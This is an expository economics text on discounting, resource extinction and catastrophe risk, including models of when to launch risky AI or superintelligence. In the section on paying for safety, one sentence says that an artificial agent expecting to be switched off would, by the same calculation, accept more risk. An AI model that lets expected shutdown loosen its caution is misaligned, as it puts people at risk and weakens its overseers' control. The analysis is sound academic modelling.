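| 0 | 0.50K | 0.55K |
| 2% | 0.40K | 0.47K |
| 5% | 0.25K | 0.37K |
| 10% | 0 | 0.25K |
| 20% | 0 | 0.16K |

Costs protect the stock less if even the last animal can be harvested at a profit. As long as the cost rises more and more steeply as the stock shrinks, the second term cannot exceed g, so a discount rate above 2g always leads to extinction. Between g and 2g, the outcome depends on the exact costs.

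Economists have disagreed about which case is normal. Vernon Smith argued in 1977 that the best plan drives any sufficiently slow-growing species to extinction. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, traced this conclusion to Smith's assumption that each additional fisherman catches less than the one before, even when the number of fish is the same. Under that assumption, a small enough crew can make a profit however few fish remain. Sinn found no good reason for the assumption. Twice as many fishermen facing the same stock should catch about twice as much, unless they get in one another's way. Without such crowding, the catch per fisherman depends only on the stock and falls to zero with it, so fishing becomes unprofitable below some stock level. If the catch per fisherman is x^β, where x is the stock and β is positive, that level is (w/p)^(1/β), where w is what the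 fisherman could earn elsewhere and p is the price of fish.

This argument holds for animals that scatter over a wide area, but not for those that gather, such as the Peruvian anchovy, where the catch per boat may stay high until the last shoal. The argument is probably also weaker for elephants and rhinos if the price of a single animal is high enough.

Whether extinction is optimal can also depend on the starting stock. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, assumed that the owner's benefit rises less than proportionally with the harvest. They found that when the discount rate exceeds the growth potential, extinction is optimal only if the initial stock is small. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, reached the same result in a model where a larger stock also makes any given harvest more valuable,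 for example because fish are easier to find.

### Why the capital stock survives

In the standard model of economic growth, which Ramsey began and David Cass and Koopmans completed in 1965, the planner saves capital instead of fish. The same rule holds in the steady state, where the marginal product of capital equals the discount rate (plus an allowance for wear and tear). But no discount rate reduces the steady capital stock to zero. If output is k^0.3, where k is capital per worker, and nothing wears out, raising the discount rate from 2 to 10 per cent cuts the steady capital stock by nine tenths.

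The two models differ in how productive the last units are. In the growth model, the marginal product of capital rises without limit as capital becomes scarce, so at some point it must exceed any discount rate. But a population of animals such as whales can grow only as fast as the animals can breed, however few are left, so a discount rate can exceed its maximum growth rate.

Olson and Roy (1996), in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production*, remark that growth theorists commonly adopt assumptions specifically to rule out extinction. Nobody has tested these assumptions by measuring the return on the last machine in an economy. Because the models assume that capital survives, they give little reassurance about a resource whose growth rate has a ceiling.

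### Stocks too small to recover

In the logistic model, the growth rate per animal is highest when animals are scarcest. In many real populations it falls again at very low numbers, because animals cannot find mates or have to breed with close relatives. The curve f(x) then starts out shallow, steepens and flattens again. If its slope at zero is below the discount rate ρ, there are two stock levels at which marginal growth equals ρ. The higher one is a candidate for a sustainable plan, but no optimal plan stays at the lower one.

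Instead there is a threshold: the best plan leads to the higher steady state if the stock starts above it, and runs the stock down to nothing if it starts below. Economists often call this threshold a Skiba point, after A. K. Skiba, who studied growth with a production curve of this shape in 1978. In the theory of renewable resources it is also called the safe standard of conservation. According to Olson and Roy, Clark conjectured that it exists, Mukul Majumdar and Tapan Mitra proved it, and Dechert and Nishimura worked out most of the details in 1983.

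When the planner cares only about the harvest, the outcome depends on how the discount rate compares with two growth rates: that of a tiny population, and the highest percentage growth rate at any population size. If the discount rate is below the first, the planner conserves any stock, however small. If it is between the two, the planner conserves the stock only when it starts above a threshold size. If it is above both, the planner may exhaust even a full stock.

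Some populations shrink by themselves once they fall below a minimum viable size. Cropper proves that extinction is optimal for these populations when the starting stock is close enough to the minimum, whatever the discount rate. This is because a population just above the minimum grows so slowly that recovery can take arbitrarily long. The only requirement is that catching some animals below the minimum is profitable. The minimum may be far above the point where catching becomes too expensive, so rising costs do not prevent extinction.

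How near the minimum a stock must be for wiping it out to be optimal depends heavily on the owner's discount rate. Suppose the excess over the minimum grows at 10 per cent a year if nobody fishes, and the owner can either sell the whole stock today or wait until it reaches twice the minimum, when the fishery would be worth four times as much as a catch equal to the minimum stock. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the owner waits only if the stock is already at least a third above the minimum. At 5 per cent the threshold is 7 per cent above the minimum, and at 2 per cent it is 0.1 per cent above, so the owner would wait up to about 70 years for the stock to recover. Cropper's theorem holds for any positive discount rate, but for a patient owner the range of stocks above the minimum where extinction is optimal is smaller than the error in any fish count.

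Cropper also notes that open access, where anyone may fish, can push a stock down near the minimum. Giving the fishery to a single profit-maximising owner at that point might only ensure the stock's extinction.

#### When the living stock has value

The thresholds change if the owner benefits from having a large stock, either because it lowers costs or because people value the animals alive. Olson and Roy show that conservation can then be optimal even if the discount rate exceeds the resource's growth rate at every stock size. In their numerical example, the population grows at 10 per cent a year when it is tiny, and its marginal growth never exceeds 37 per cent.

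At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the owner stops harvesting small stocks until they recover, and never causes extinction. At 45 per cent, the owner wipes out stocks below a threshold and conserves those above it. At 47 per cent, the owner wipes out both small and large stocks and conserves only those in between. In this example, a large stock today reduces the value of leaving animals for tomorrow, so its owner would leave relatively few. Extinction is optimal from a stock that small, so the owner takes everything at once.

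#### Tipping points

Ecologists increasingly think that many populations switch to a less fertile regime below some tipping point, rather than slowing down gradually. A rainforest, for instance, can lose so many trees that rainfall declines and savanna replaces the forest. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (To, 2026) works out the best harvest when growth drops by a fixed proportion at a known tipping point. If the drop is severe, the discount rate is low and the tipping point is not too high, a planner who starts above the tipping point keeps the stock in the fertile regime.

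A planner who starts with a stock below the fertile regime may face another threshold, which depends on preferences as well as biology. Above this threshold, the planner cuts the harvest until the stock returns to the fertile regime. Below it, recovery is possible but would require too many years of small harvests, so the planner accepts a permanently poorer stock. At a high discount rate, the fertile steady state can disappear. The planner then fishes less for a while to postpone the switch to the poorer regime, but eventually lets it happen. The planner never drives the stock to extinction in this model because To assumes, as growth theorists do, that marginal growth is infinite at zero stock.

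Recovery is harder if the stock has to climb well above the old tipping point before fertility returns, which ecologists call hysteresis. A small accident can then push the stock below the tipping point, and if the loss of fertility is large, the best plan may be never to bring the stock back. One paper cites the cod of the north-west Atlantic, which collapsed in the early 1990s. They recovered modestly between 2005 and 2016, then stopped recovering, despite more than three decades of restricted fishing. This fits a model with hysteresis but is little evidence about discounting, because the authorities restricted fishing to try to bring the cod back.

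### When growth is random

Weather, disease and food supply make real populations fluctuate. Alvarez and Hening (2018), in *Optimal Sustainable Harvesting of Populations in Random Environments*, study a population whose growth varies at random and an owner who earns the same amount from every animal. The owner does best by setting a ceiling on the population, harvesting whatever exceeds it and taking nothing when the population is below it.

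They prove that a higher discount rate lowers the ceiling. As the rate approaches zero, the ceiling approaches the one that gives the largest average catch in the long run. More volatile growth raises the ceiling and reduces the owner's expected earnings. In the random version of the logistic model, the ceiling is always above (K/2)(1 - ρ/g), the stock the owner would keep if growth were steady. With random growth, however, the population spends much of its time below the ceiling.

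These results hold only if the discount rate is lower than g, which is now the expected growth rate of a small population. Otherwise the expected growth of any remaining animals doesn't make up for the delay, and the best plan is again to take them all at once. The population must also be able to survive without harvesting, which in the logistic case means that g is greater than σ²/2, where σ measures the size of the random fluctuations. Fluctuations matter because a population that halves one year and grows by half the next loses a quarter of its members, even though its average growth rate is zero. If g is 10 per cent, the population can survive fluctuations of 30 per cent a year, but with fluctuations of 50 per cent it dwindles even without hunting.

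Russell Lande and colleagues reached a grimmer conclusion in 1994. In a passage quoted by Alvarez and Hening, Lande's group warned that immediate extinction will often be the most profitable plan even at discount rates below the critical value for steady growth, and that "for the common good, economic discounting should be avoided" in managing biological resources. The conclusions presumably differ because Alvarez and Hening assume that chance alone never reduces a population to zero in a finite time. In reality, a few bad years can wipe out a small herd, and an owner who knows this has less reason to preserve one.

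### Extinction without impatience

It can be optimal to exhaust a resource even when it breeds well at low numbers and the discount rate is well below its growth rate. Farzin and Akao offer two reasons, one more convincing than the other.

In their less convincing example, fishing is a community's only work, and people's utility depends on both the catch c and the hours they work, because they value having work. Catching more fish takes disproportionately more hours. With suitable numbers, utility becomes proportional to a power of c greater than 1, such as c^1.1, so doubling the catch more than doubles utility. Farzin and Akao conclude that full employment is then always optimal. If a fully employed community catches more than the maximum sustainable yield, the optimal plan is therefore to exhaust the stock as fast as possible, whatever the discount rate.

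This conclusion seems too strong. Suppose a logistic stock starts at its carrying capacity with g at 10 per cent, full employment means catching twice the maximum sustainable yield, and utility is c^1.1. Full employment then exhausts the stock in 31 years. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, catching the maximum sustainable yield forever gives roughly 70 per cent more discounted utility than full employment does, and alternating between full work and none would do slightly better than that. Farzin and Akao are right that a moderate harvest is never the best choice at any single moment, but it does not follow that extinction is the best plan. The conclusion does hold, however patient the community is, if it insists on full employment every year and has no other jobs to offer, because it then cannot catch less now to preserve the stock for later.

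The other reason is competition. Suppose several people fish the same stock, and each expects the others to fish as hard as they can until no fish are left. The others will then catch most of the fish that any one person leaves. Farzin and Akao report a theorem by Gerhard Sorger (1998) that gives the exact condition under which everyone's best response is to do the same. The condition is more likely to hold when there are many users, each can catch a lot, or they discount heavily.

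Users who share a resource can, however, wipe it out even when the discount rate is low. In Farzin and Akao's numerical example, the stock can grow at up to 120 per cent a year and the discount rate is 3 per cent. A single owner would keep the stock at 49 per cent of carrying capacity. But if the users can together catch twice the maximum sustainable yield, Sorger's condition holds with seven or more users, and they empty a fully stocked sea in less than three years. Seven users would still be enough at a discount rate arbitrarily close to zero.

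Sorger shows that there can also be many equilibria in which the same users limit their catch and the stock survives, some of them almost as good for everyone as a single owner's plan. For some numbers of users and catching capacities, both ruinous and sustainable equilibria exist, and the theory doesn't determine which one people end up in. Of two communities with the same fish, boats and patience, one could therefore conserve its stock while the other exhausts it. A community that has fished sustainably for generations could also start exhausting its stock without any visible cause.

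## How much risk of catastrophe does a discounting planner accept?

Oil wells and fisheries run out because people use them up. Things can also end by accident, through a war, a disease or a failed technology, with a probability that people only partly control. In the simplest case, this probability is a constant yearly hazard rate M that nobody can change.

Humanity then survives to time t with probability e^(-Mt). If the planner gives no value to anything after the catastrophe, utility at time t has the weight e^(-ρt) × e^(-Mt), and a steady utility of u per year is worth

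u/(ρ + M).

The hazard therefore has the same effect as extra impatience. For example, with a discount rate of 1 per cent and no hazard, the 50 units of oil that people could do without last about 120 years. Adding a hazard of 4 per cent a year reduces this to 69 years, if the catastrophe does not come first.

The idea of weighting later utility by the chance of being alive to enjoy it goes back to Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. A person's hazard rises with age. On the illustrative mortality curve in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality* (Milevsky, 2011), it goes from 0.8 per cent a year at age 65 to about 11 per cent at 90. Stern's review of climate economics applied the idea to humanity as a whole. It discounted utility only because humanity might not survive, so its rate of 0.1 per cent a year is strictly a hazard M, with ρ at zero. That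 rate implies a nearly 10 per cent chance of extinction per century.

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare how the risk of human extinction and the risk of individual death affect discounting. Let M be the yearly risk of extinction and m be one person's yearly risk of dying while humanity survives. A selfish person has a discount factor of (1-M)(1-m), which treats the two risks alike. For someone who values their descendants' utility as much as their own, in a population that replaces its dead, the factor is just 1-M, because children make up for ordinary deaths but not for extinction. Extinction adds to the discount rate only because its date is uncertain. If everyone knew the date, they would plan for a fixed number of years and give each year its full weight.

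### Paying for safety

Usually people can reduce a danger if they give something up. Suppose a safe action pays a at every step, where a is between 0 and 1. A risky action pays 1, but with probability q it ends the process for good and pays nothing on that step. Always playing safe is worth a/(1-γ). Let V be the value of always taking the risk. With probability 1-q the agent receives 1 and is back where it started, one step later, so V = (1-q)(1 + γV), which gives

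V = (1-q)/(1 - γ(1-q)).

The agent's situation is the same at every step while the process runs, so it gains nothing by alternating between the two actions. Comparing the two values shows that the risky action is optimal when

q ≤ (1-a)(1-γ)/(1 - γ + aγ).

| Safe action pays | Limit on q at γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 8.3% | 0.89% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 0.99% | 0.10% |
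| 0.9 | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.011% |

The highest risk per step that a patient agent accepts is roughly (1-a)/a divided by its effective horizon, so a horizon ten times longer cuts this limit to about a tenth. The limit falls to zero as γ approaches 1. An agent that does not discount refuses any repeated risk, because the process would be certain to end eventually.

However, patience reduces risk less than the table suggests, because a patient agent takes about the same total risk as an impatient one, spread over a longer time. When the safe action gives half the reward of the risky one, an agent taking the most risk it will accept has a 61 to 63 per cent chance of ending the process within one effective horizon, whether that horizon is 10 steps or 1,000.

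As in Koopmans's problem, the result depends on where the zero point of utility is set. The number a measures how much better the safe action is than the terminal state, so an agent will accept almost any risk if the safe action is barely better. It would also accept more risk if the process could recover after a collapse.

A danger that the agent cannot control makes it less careful about the dangers it can control. Suppose γ is 0.999 and the safe action gives a reward of 0.5, but the process also has an unavoidable 1 per cent chance of ending between steps. The effective discount factor is then 0.999 × 0.99, or about 0.989, and the agent accepts an additional risk of 1.1 per cent per step instead of 0.1 per cent. The same calculation applies to an artificial agent that expects someone to switch it off.

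### When pollution brings the danger

The risk of environmental catastrophe often grows as pollution accumulates or a resource is depleted. Economists began to study this in the 1970s. *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (Cropper, 1976) considers events that reduce consumption to zero, either temporarily, like radioactive pollution from a nuclear plant, or permanently, like accidentally using up a resource that has no substitute. *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse* (Clarke and Reed, 1994) examines an avoidable risk of irreversible catastrophe, where the risk stays the same or increases as pollution rises.

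In these models, the risk of catastrophe makes the future count for less, which gives the planner a reason to consume now and let pollution build up. But the risk also gives the planner a reason to pollute less, because doing so makes the catastrophe less likely, or less harmful if it comes. In *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, de Zeeuw and Zemel built a model simple enough to show when each reason outweighs the other.

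In their model, emissions E bring a benefit of βE - E²/2 per year, where β is a positive constant. Emissions add to a stock of pollution P, which decays naturally at rate α and does damage of DP²/2 per year. If there is no threat of catastrophe, the best plan leads to the stock

P = β(ρ + α)/(D + α(ρ + α)).

A more impatient planner ends up with more pollution, because the benefit of emitting comes at once and much of the damage comes later.

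Now suppose a catastrophe has a constant hazard rate h. If it is a "doomsday" after which nothing has any value, h adds to ρ and the planner pollutes more. If it instead permanently raises the damage coefficient D, which de Zeeuw and Zemel call a regime shift, the planner pollutes less. For example, suppose ρ is 2 per cent, α is 5 per cent, h is 2 per cent, and D is such that, without any threat, pollution settles at 50 per cent of the level it would reach if the planner ignored the damage. The threat of doomsday raises this to 56 per cent. The threat that D will quadruple lowers it to 42 per cent, and once D has quadrupled, the planner reduces pollution to 20 per cent.

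The worse event leads to less caution because the planner in this example can't change the probability of either event, only how much it stands to lose. Doomsday destroys whatever future there would have been, and a polluted future is worth less, so pollution reduces the loss. A regime shift does more harm the more pollution there already is, which gives the planner a reason to pollute less. Giving extinction a huge negative value instead of zero would make no difference, because the planner can't make it less likely.

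If the hazard rises with pollution, the planner can reduce it by polluting less, and may respond with caution even to the threat of doomsday. Whether it does depends on how steeply the hazard rises and how patient the planner is, so the same hazard can lead a patient planner to cut pollution and an impatient one to pollute faster. In the same example, suppose the hazard is 2 per cent a year at the level where pollution would otherwise settle. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the planner cuts pollution if a 1 per cent increase in pollution raises the hazard by more than 1 per cent of its value. That threshold falls to half a per cent at a discount rate of 0.1 per cent and rises to 4.2 per cent at a discount rate of 10 per cent.

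A planner is always more careful when the hazard of a regime shift depends on pollution. If the hazard rises steeply enough with pollution, the planner keeps pollution below the level it would choose after the shift, when there is no longer a shift to prevent. But if a country can pay to reduce the damage from a future shift, for instance by raising its dykes, de Zeeuw and Zemel find that its best plan is to pollute more, even before it has spent the money.

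The effect of a possible catastrophe on the best plan also depends on what triggers it. Tsur and Zemel (1998), in *Resource exploitation under environmental uncertainty*, distinguish endogenous events, which happen when exploitation crosses an unknown threshold, from exogenous ones, which depend on random conditions such as the weather. An endogenous risk always leads to more conservation. The planner can remove it entirely by going no further, because every level the stock has already reached is known to be safe. With an exogenous risk, no plan is completely safe, and more conservation is assured only if the event is reversible. If a reversible event imposes a fixed cost, and neither that cost nor the hazard depends on the stock, the risk does not change the best plan.

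### Does more danger reduce the incentive to prevent it?

Growiec and Prettner argue that people who come to think extinction is more likely will become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in reducing the risk. This would make extinction even more likely. They offer this paradox as an explanation for why humanity spends so little on preventing pandemics, climate change and disasters caused by artificial intelligence.

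The formula u/(ρ + M) lets us check this. Its slope with respect to M shows that a very small cut in the hazard is worth

u/(ρ + M)²

per unit of hazard removed, which does fall as M rises. But removing the hazard altogether raises the value of the future from u/(ρ + M) to u/ρ, a gain of

uM/(ρ(ρ + M)),

and this increases with M. The table gives the value of three kinds of permanent prevention for ρ = 1 per cent, measured in years of present utility.

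| Hazard M per year | Cutting M by 0.1 percentage points | Halving M | Removing M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.1 | 4.3 | 9.1 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 16.7 | 50 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 7.6 | 90.9 |

The paradox holds in the first column of values and fails in the last. Halving the hazard is an intermediate case, worth most when M is about 1.4 times ρ. Greater danger therefore makes projects that reduce a large risk by a small fixed amount less attractive, just as curing one disease is worth less to someone who will probably die of another. But greater danger makes a project that would end the risk more attractive.

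Growiec and Prettner's conclusion is weaker still because they include no reason for discounting except death. In a population of constant size, ρ is then zero and the future is worth u/M. Halving the hazard M doubles this value, whether M is 0.1 or 10 per cent, so the planner would permanently give up as much as half of all utility to halve it. Removing the hazard would be worth an infinite amount.

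Growiec and Prettner also say that governments currently behave as if M were about zero. Someone who believes that has no reason to give up anything for prevention. If ρ is 1 per cent, persuading them that M is 1 per cent would make them willing to give up 50 years of present utility to remove the risk. So acknowledging the risk increases the incentive to prevent it in the case that they regard as typical.

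The argument also holds only if the danger lasts, because a high risk of extinction this year does not by itself weaken the case for prevention now. Cutting this year's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.1 per cent of the value of the future, whatever this year's risk is. That future is worth only about nine years of present utility if an annual risk of 10 per cent continues for ever, but 100 years if the risk disappears after this year.

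Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for an intervention that people believe would lower the risk. People pay for prevention only when they believe this, so the exception covers nearly every case the paradox was meant to describe. The remaining claim is that a persistent danger discourages small improvements in safety, as well as investments such as schools or railways that bring benefits later and do not reduce the danger. Ordinary impatience is a simpler obstacle, because it lowers the value of prevention in every column of the table. At ρ = 5 per cent, removing a hazard of 1 per cent is worth 3.3 years of present utility instead of 50.

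### Growth against extinction

A dangerous technology may also make people much richer or healthier if it works. Suppose it kills everyone immediately with probability q and otherwise raises utility from u to v forever. At discount rate ρ, the gamble is worth (1-q)v/ρ and refusing it is worth u/ρ, so the planner accepts if q is less than 1 - u/v, whatever the discount rate. If the danger comes first and the benefits arrive later, the discount rate does matter, and a more patient planner accepts more risk. This reverses the result for the repeated risk, where the reward was immediate and the loss lay mostly in the future.

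The economist Charles Jones published a model in 2024 in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best length of time is highly sensitive to how fast the marginal utility of consumption falls. A simplified version shows why. Let consumption c grow at rate g while the AI runs and stay constant afterwards, and let h be the yearly risk. Running the AI a little longer adds g × c × u'(c) to utility in every later year, but puts u(c) in every later year at risk. The planner therefore continues as long as

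g c u'(c) > h u(c).

The discount rate cancels out here too, because both sides are permanent streams. Suppose g is 10 per cent, h is 1 per cent, and people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption, so that u = 6cu' at the start. If η is 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, accepts a 33 per cent chance of extinction, and makes the survivors about 55 times richer. If η is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, after accepting about a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

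Discounting matters again if consumption would have grown without the AI. Growth makes the future that extinction would destroy worth more, especially to a patient planner, so a less patient planner accepts more risk. If consumption would grow at 2 per cent a year, with η = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, a planner with a discount rate of 1 per cent never turns the AI on. A planner with a discount rate of 2 per cent runs it for 10 years, and one with a rate of 5 per cent runs it for 16 years, with a 15 per cent chance of extinction.

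Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that could do all economically valuable work better than people. They find that a realistically risk-averse planner would give up a great deal to reduce the chance of extinction, and would often prefer not to develop the technology unless that chance can be brought to zero. This result reverses only if utility has no upper bound. In the example with η = 2, utility that is 6 today can never rise above 7, so even limitless wealth justifies a one-off risk of at most one in seven.

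A planner who has to wait for that wealth accepts less risk. If consumption would otherwise stay constant but would grow at 10 per cent a year after a success, the planner tolerates a risk of 14 per cent at a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, 10 per cent at 5 per cent and 7.7 per cent at 10 per cent. Impatience makes this planner more cautious because the benefits of success come mostly in the future, while extinction would also end present consumption.

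Growth may also reduce danger in the long run. Bostrom summarises a 2020 paper in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that humanity is now advanced enough to build catastrophic technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raises the risk at first. Because the added risk comes before the added safety, the argument should appeal more to patient planners.

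### When to launch

Bostrom asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, if the launch could kill everyone. He considers only the interests of people now alive and compares them to a patient deciding on risky surgery for a fatal illness. In his model, people live another 40 years on average without a launch. A successful launch reduces everyone's mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never, and a year of life is equally good either way, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97 per cent. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the limit falls to 44 per cent because most of the extra centuries count for little.

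Waiting is another option, since work on safety can reduce the risk. Let m₀ be yearly mortality before the launch and m₁ mortality afterwards, and let the risk of a fatal launch fall at rate s. Delay costs lives at the rate m₀, but it makes success more likely. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ - m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + s),

or at once if it is already lower. A higher ρ reduces this threshold and so postpones the launch. The effect can be large. With an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by 1 per cent of itself each year, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommend an immediate launch without discounting and a wait of 29 years at a discount rate of 3 per cent.

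The effect of discounting can reverse if superintelligence also makes each year of life better, because an impatient person wants the improvement soon. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year.

| Quality of life after the launch | Years to wait, ρ = 0 | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 9.4 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| Twice as good | 9.2 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
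| Ten times as good | 9.1 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

The formulas imply that discounting brings the launch forward when life afterwards is more than 1 + (m₀ - m₁)/s times as good as before. This threshold is about 1.2 in the table's case, but 3.4 if the risk falls by 1 per cent a year. When progress is slow, many people die during the long wait, so saving lives remains the main reason to hurry unless life afterwards is much better.

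The risk a planner accepts also depends heavily on whose deaths count. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. For a planner who cares about everyone who might ever live, ordinary deaths are not a reason to hurry as long as new people replace the dead, and m₀ becomes the yearly risk that humanity dies out from a cause other than the launch. Suppose that risk is 0.1 per cent before the launch and 0.01 per cent after it, life afterwards is twice as good, and the risk of a fatal launch falls by a tenth each year. A planner who does not discount then waits until the launch risk has fallen to 0.9 per cent, while one who discounts at 3 per cent a year launches when it reaches 12 per cent.

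Bostrom finds a similar pattern even for people now alive if, before the launch, medicine cuts annual mortality to 1 in 1,400. The best pause is then longer at a discount rate of 1.5 per cent than at 3 per cent, especially when the initial risk is high. Few people would die while waiting, so the main remaining reason to launch early is impatience for a better life.

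## Does dropping the discount rate, or changing its form, solve the problem?

Dropping the discount rate removes the impatience that can lead a planner to exhaust a resource early or sacrifice the future for a prize. But over an endless future, a planner who does not discount may have no best plan.

### No discounting

Without discounting, a planner who divides a fixed stock among infinitely many periods, with diminishing marginal utility, has no best plan. If a plan gave two periods different amounts, giving each the average would use the same stock and yield more utility, so a best plan would have to give every period the same amount. That amount can't be positive, because the stock would run out, and it can't be zero, because consuming anything at all would be better. Mitra and Sorger (2014), in *Non-cooperative resource exploitation by patient players*, trace this result to a 1967 paper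 by the mathematician David Gale.

At a zero discount rate, the planner always gains by spreading the stock more thinly. Take 50 units of the oil that people could do without, whose first drop has a marginal utility of 1. Spread evenly over 100 years, it yields a total utility of 37.5, and over 1,000 years it yields 48.75. Spreading it further brings the total closer to 50 but never reaches it, so no plan is best. A planner with a tiny positive discount rate has a best plan, but the lower the rate, the less oil it uses each year. As the rate approaches zero, the plan approaches leaving all the oil in the ground for ever, which is the worst plan of all. Koopmans's doomsday problem has a solution at a zero rate only because people there need a minimum amount each year, which limits how thinly the planner can spread the stock.

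An agent that does not discount can also wait forever, because waiting always improves the prize. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which an agent can collect a prize once. The prize is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At every step the agent can get a larger prize by waiting one more step, but if it always waits, it gets nothing.

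Koopmans met the same difficulty in growth theory. Shiell (2005) explains in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* that it arises when the population grows exponentially and the planner gives every person equal weight. Saving lets a later generation consume the accumulated capital all at once. The later this happens, the more people benefit, so the planner keeps saving and no generation ever consumes the capital.

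With a constant population, or if the planner does not weight utility by population, productive capital removes the difficulty. Koopmans found that zero is then the lowest discount rate at which a best growth path exists. Total utility may be infinite, so the planner instead adds up how far utility falls short of the golden rule, the highest level the economy can sustain indefinitely. For a fishery, this is the maximum sustainable yield. A planner who does not discount builds up capital until utility reaches that level. In *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*, Ray proves that a discounting planner whose capital stock settles down ends at or below the golden-rule stock, although he constructs an unusual economy where the stock keeps cycling above it.

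With capital, dropping the discount rate can also work in an economy that runs on a finite resource. In *The Malleability of Undiscounted Utilitarianism as a Criterion of Intergenerational Justice*, Asheim and Buchholz (2000) prove that any efficient path on which consumption never falls is the best path under some undiscounted utility function. Constant consumption in the four economists' model of capital and oil is one such path.

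Dasgupta replied to Arrow that a more sharply curved utility function can spare the first generation from saving too much, and Asheim and Buchholz give an example that supports him. Suppose there are two generations, and each unit the first one saves becomes four units for the second. If the first generation has two units, a planner with utility √c and a discount factor of 1/2 would have it consume one and save the other, which gives the second generation four. A planner who does not discount but has the more sharply curved utility ln c would choose the same plan.

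Competition restores a solution to the original fixed-stock problem, though not an attractive one. Mitra and Sorger study several users of one stock, each of whom takes a fixed share of what is left in every period. They prove that an equilibrium exists even if nobody discounts, provided η is low enough. With two users and η = 1/3, their condition implies that each takes 38 per cent of the remaining stock per period. Although neither discounts the future, together they deplete the stock as fast as a single owner with a discount factor of 0.62.

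### Overtaking

When two plans both have infinite total utility, a planner can still compare their running totals. Under the overtaking criterion, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker introduced in 1965, one plan is at least as good as another if its running total is never behind after some date. Gale used a slightly weaker version, the catching-up criterion, under which any shortfall only has to shrink to zero in the limit. In his main result, he proved in 1967 that an undiscounted best plan exists in growing economies with many sectors, as Majumdar and Peleg (1992) recall in *A Note on Optimal Development in a Multi-sector Nonconvex Economy*.

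In the earlier example, where an agent could either receive 1 unit at every step or take 50 units and end the process, the overtaking criterion favors continuing. The total from continuing overtakes the prize after 50 steps, and it would overtake a prize of a billion after a billion steps. But the criterion does not help choose a plan for using the finite stock, because averaging consumption across any two unequal periods still gives a plan that overtakes the original.

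This criterion also leaves some plans unranked. Suppose one plan yields 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, … and the other yields 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …, so the plan with the higher running total changes at every step. *Sustainable Development* (2013) calls both this criterion and Ramsey's "seriously incomplete" for this kind of reason. *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) instead sums the discounted differences between the two plans and lets the discount factor rise towards 1. In this example the sum shrinks to zero, so the plans tie.

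Whenever overtaking ranks one plan at least as high as another, Jonsson and Voorneveld's criterion does too, and it also ranks some pairs that overtaking cannot. It still leaves some pairs unranked, as must any rule that can be written down explicitly, treats all generations alike and counts any gain to one of them as an improvement.

### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

Under the average-reward criterion, an agent maximises its long-run average reward per step, so a loss confined to a finite period does not change that average. A fishing fleet that overfishes for a century and then lets the stock recover has the same long-run average catch as one that never overfishes.

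Judging plans by their long-run average utility makes all plans for consuming a finite stock equally good. If the stock is R and consuming nothing has a utility of zero, the average utility over n periods is at most the utility of consuming R/n in one period, which approaches zero as n grows. By this criterion, burning all the oil on the first day is as good as making it last a thousand years.

The long-run average criterion is as strict about irreversible loss as overtaking. An agent that can sustain a positive average will reject any policy that eventually ends in a terminal state with no reward, however much reward it collects first. However, this holds only if the agent can avoid termination. If the process has even a one-in-a-million chance of stopping at each step regardless of what the agent does, every policy has a long-run average of zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer a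 million steps of reward to a single one.

A Blackwell-optimal policy avoids this indifference. It is a single policy that is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. It achieves the highest possible average reward and takes account of finite gains and losses when averages tie. If an end is unavoidable, it maximises the expected total reward before that end.

In 1962, the American statistician David Blackwell proved that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors γ close enough to 1. Such an MDP has only finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state, and at any given γ one of them is optimal. Each policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of any two policies are either always equal or equal at only finitely many discount factors. Above the largest of these discount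 factors, the ranking of the policies never changes.

The proof covers a stock that comes in whole barrels, but not one that can be divided without limit, because such a stock can be used in infinitely many ways. With 100 barrels and utility √c, the Blackwell-optimal policy is to burn one barrel per period until they are gone. A discounting agent does this only if it would rather burn the last barrel in the hundredth period than add it to the first. That requires γ⁹⁹ to be at least √2 - 1, so γ must be at least 0.991, an effective horizon of about 113 periods. With 1,000 barrels, the horizon must be at least about 1,130 periods.

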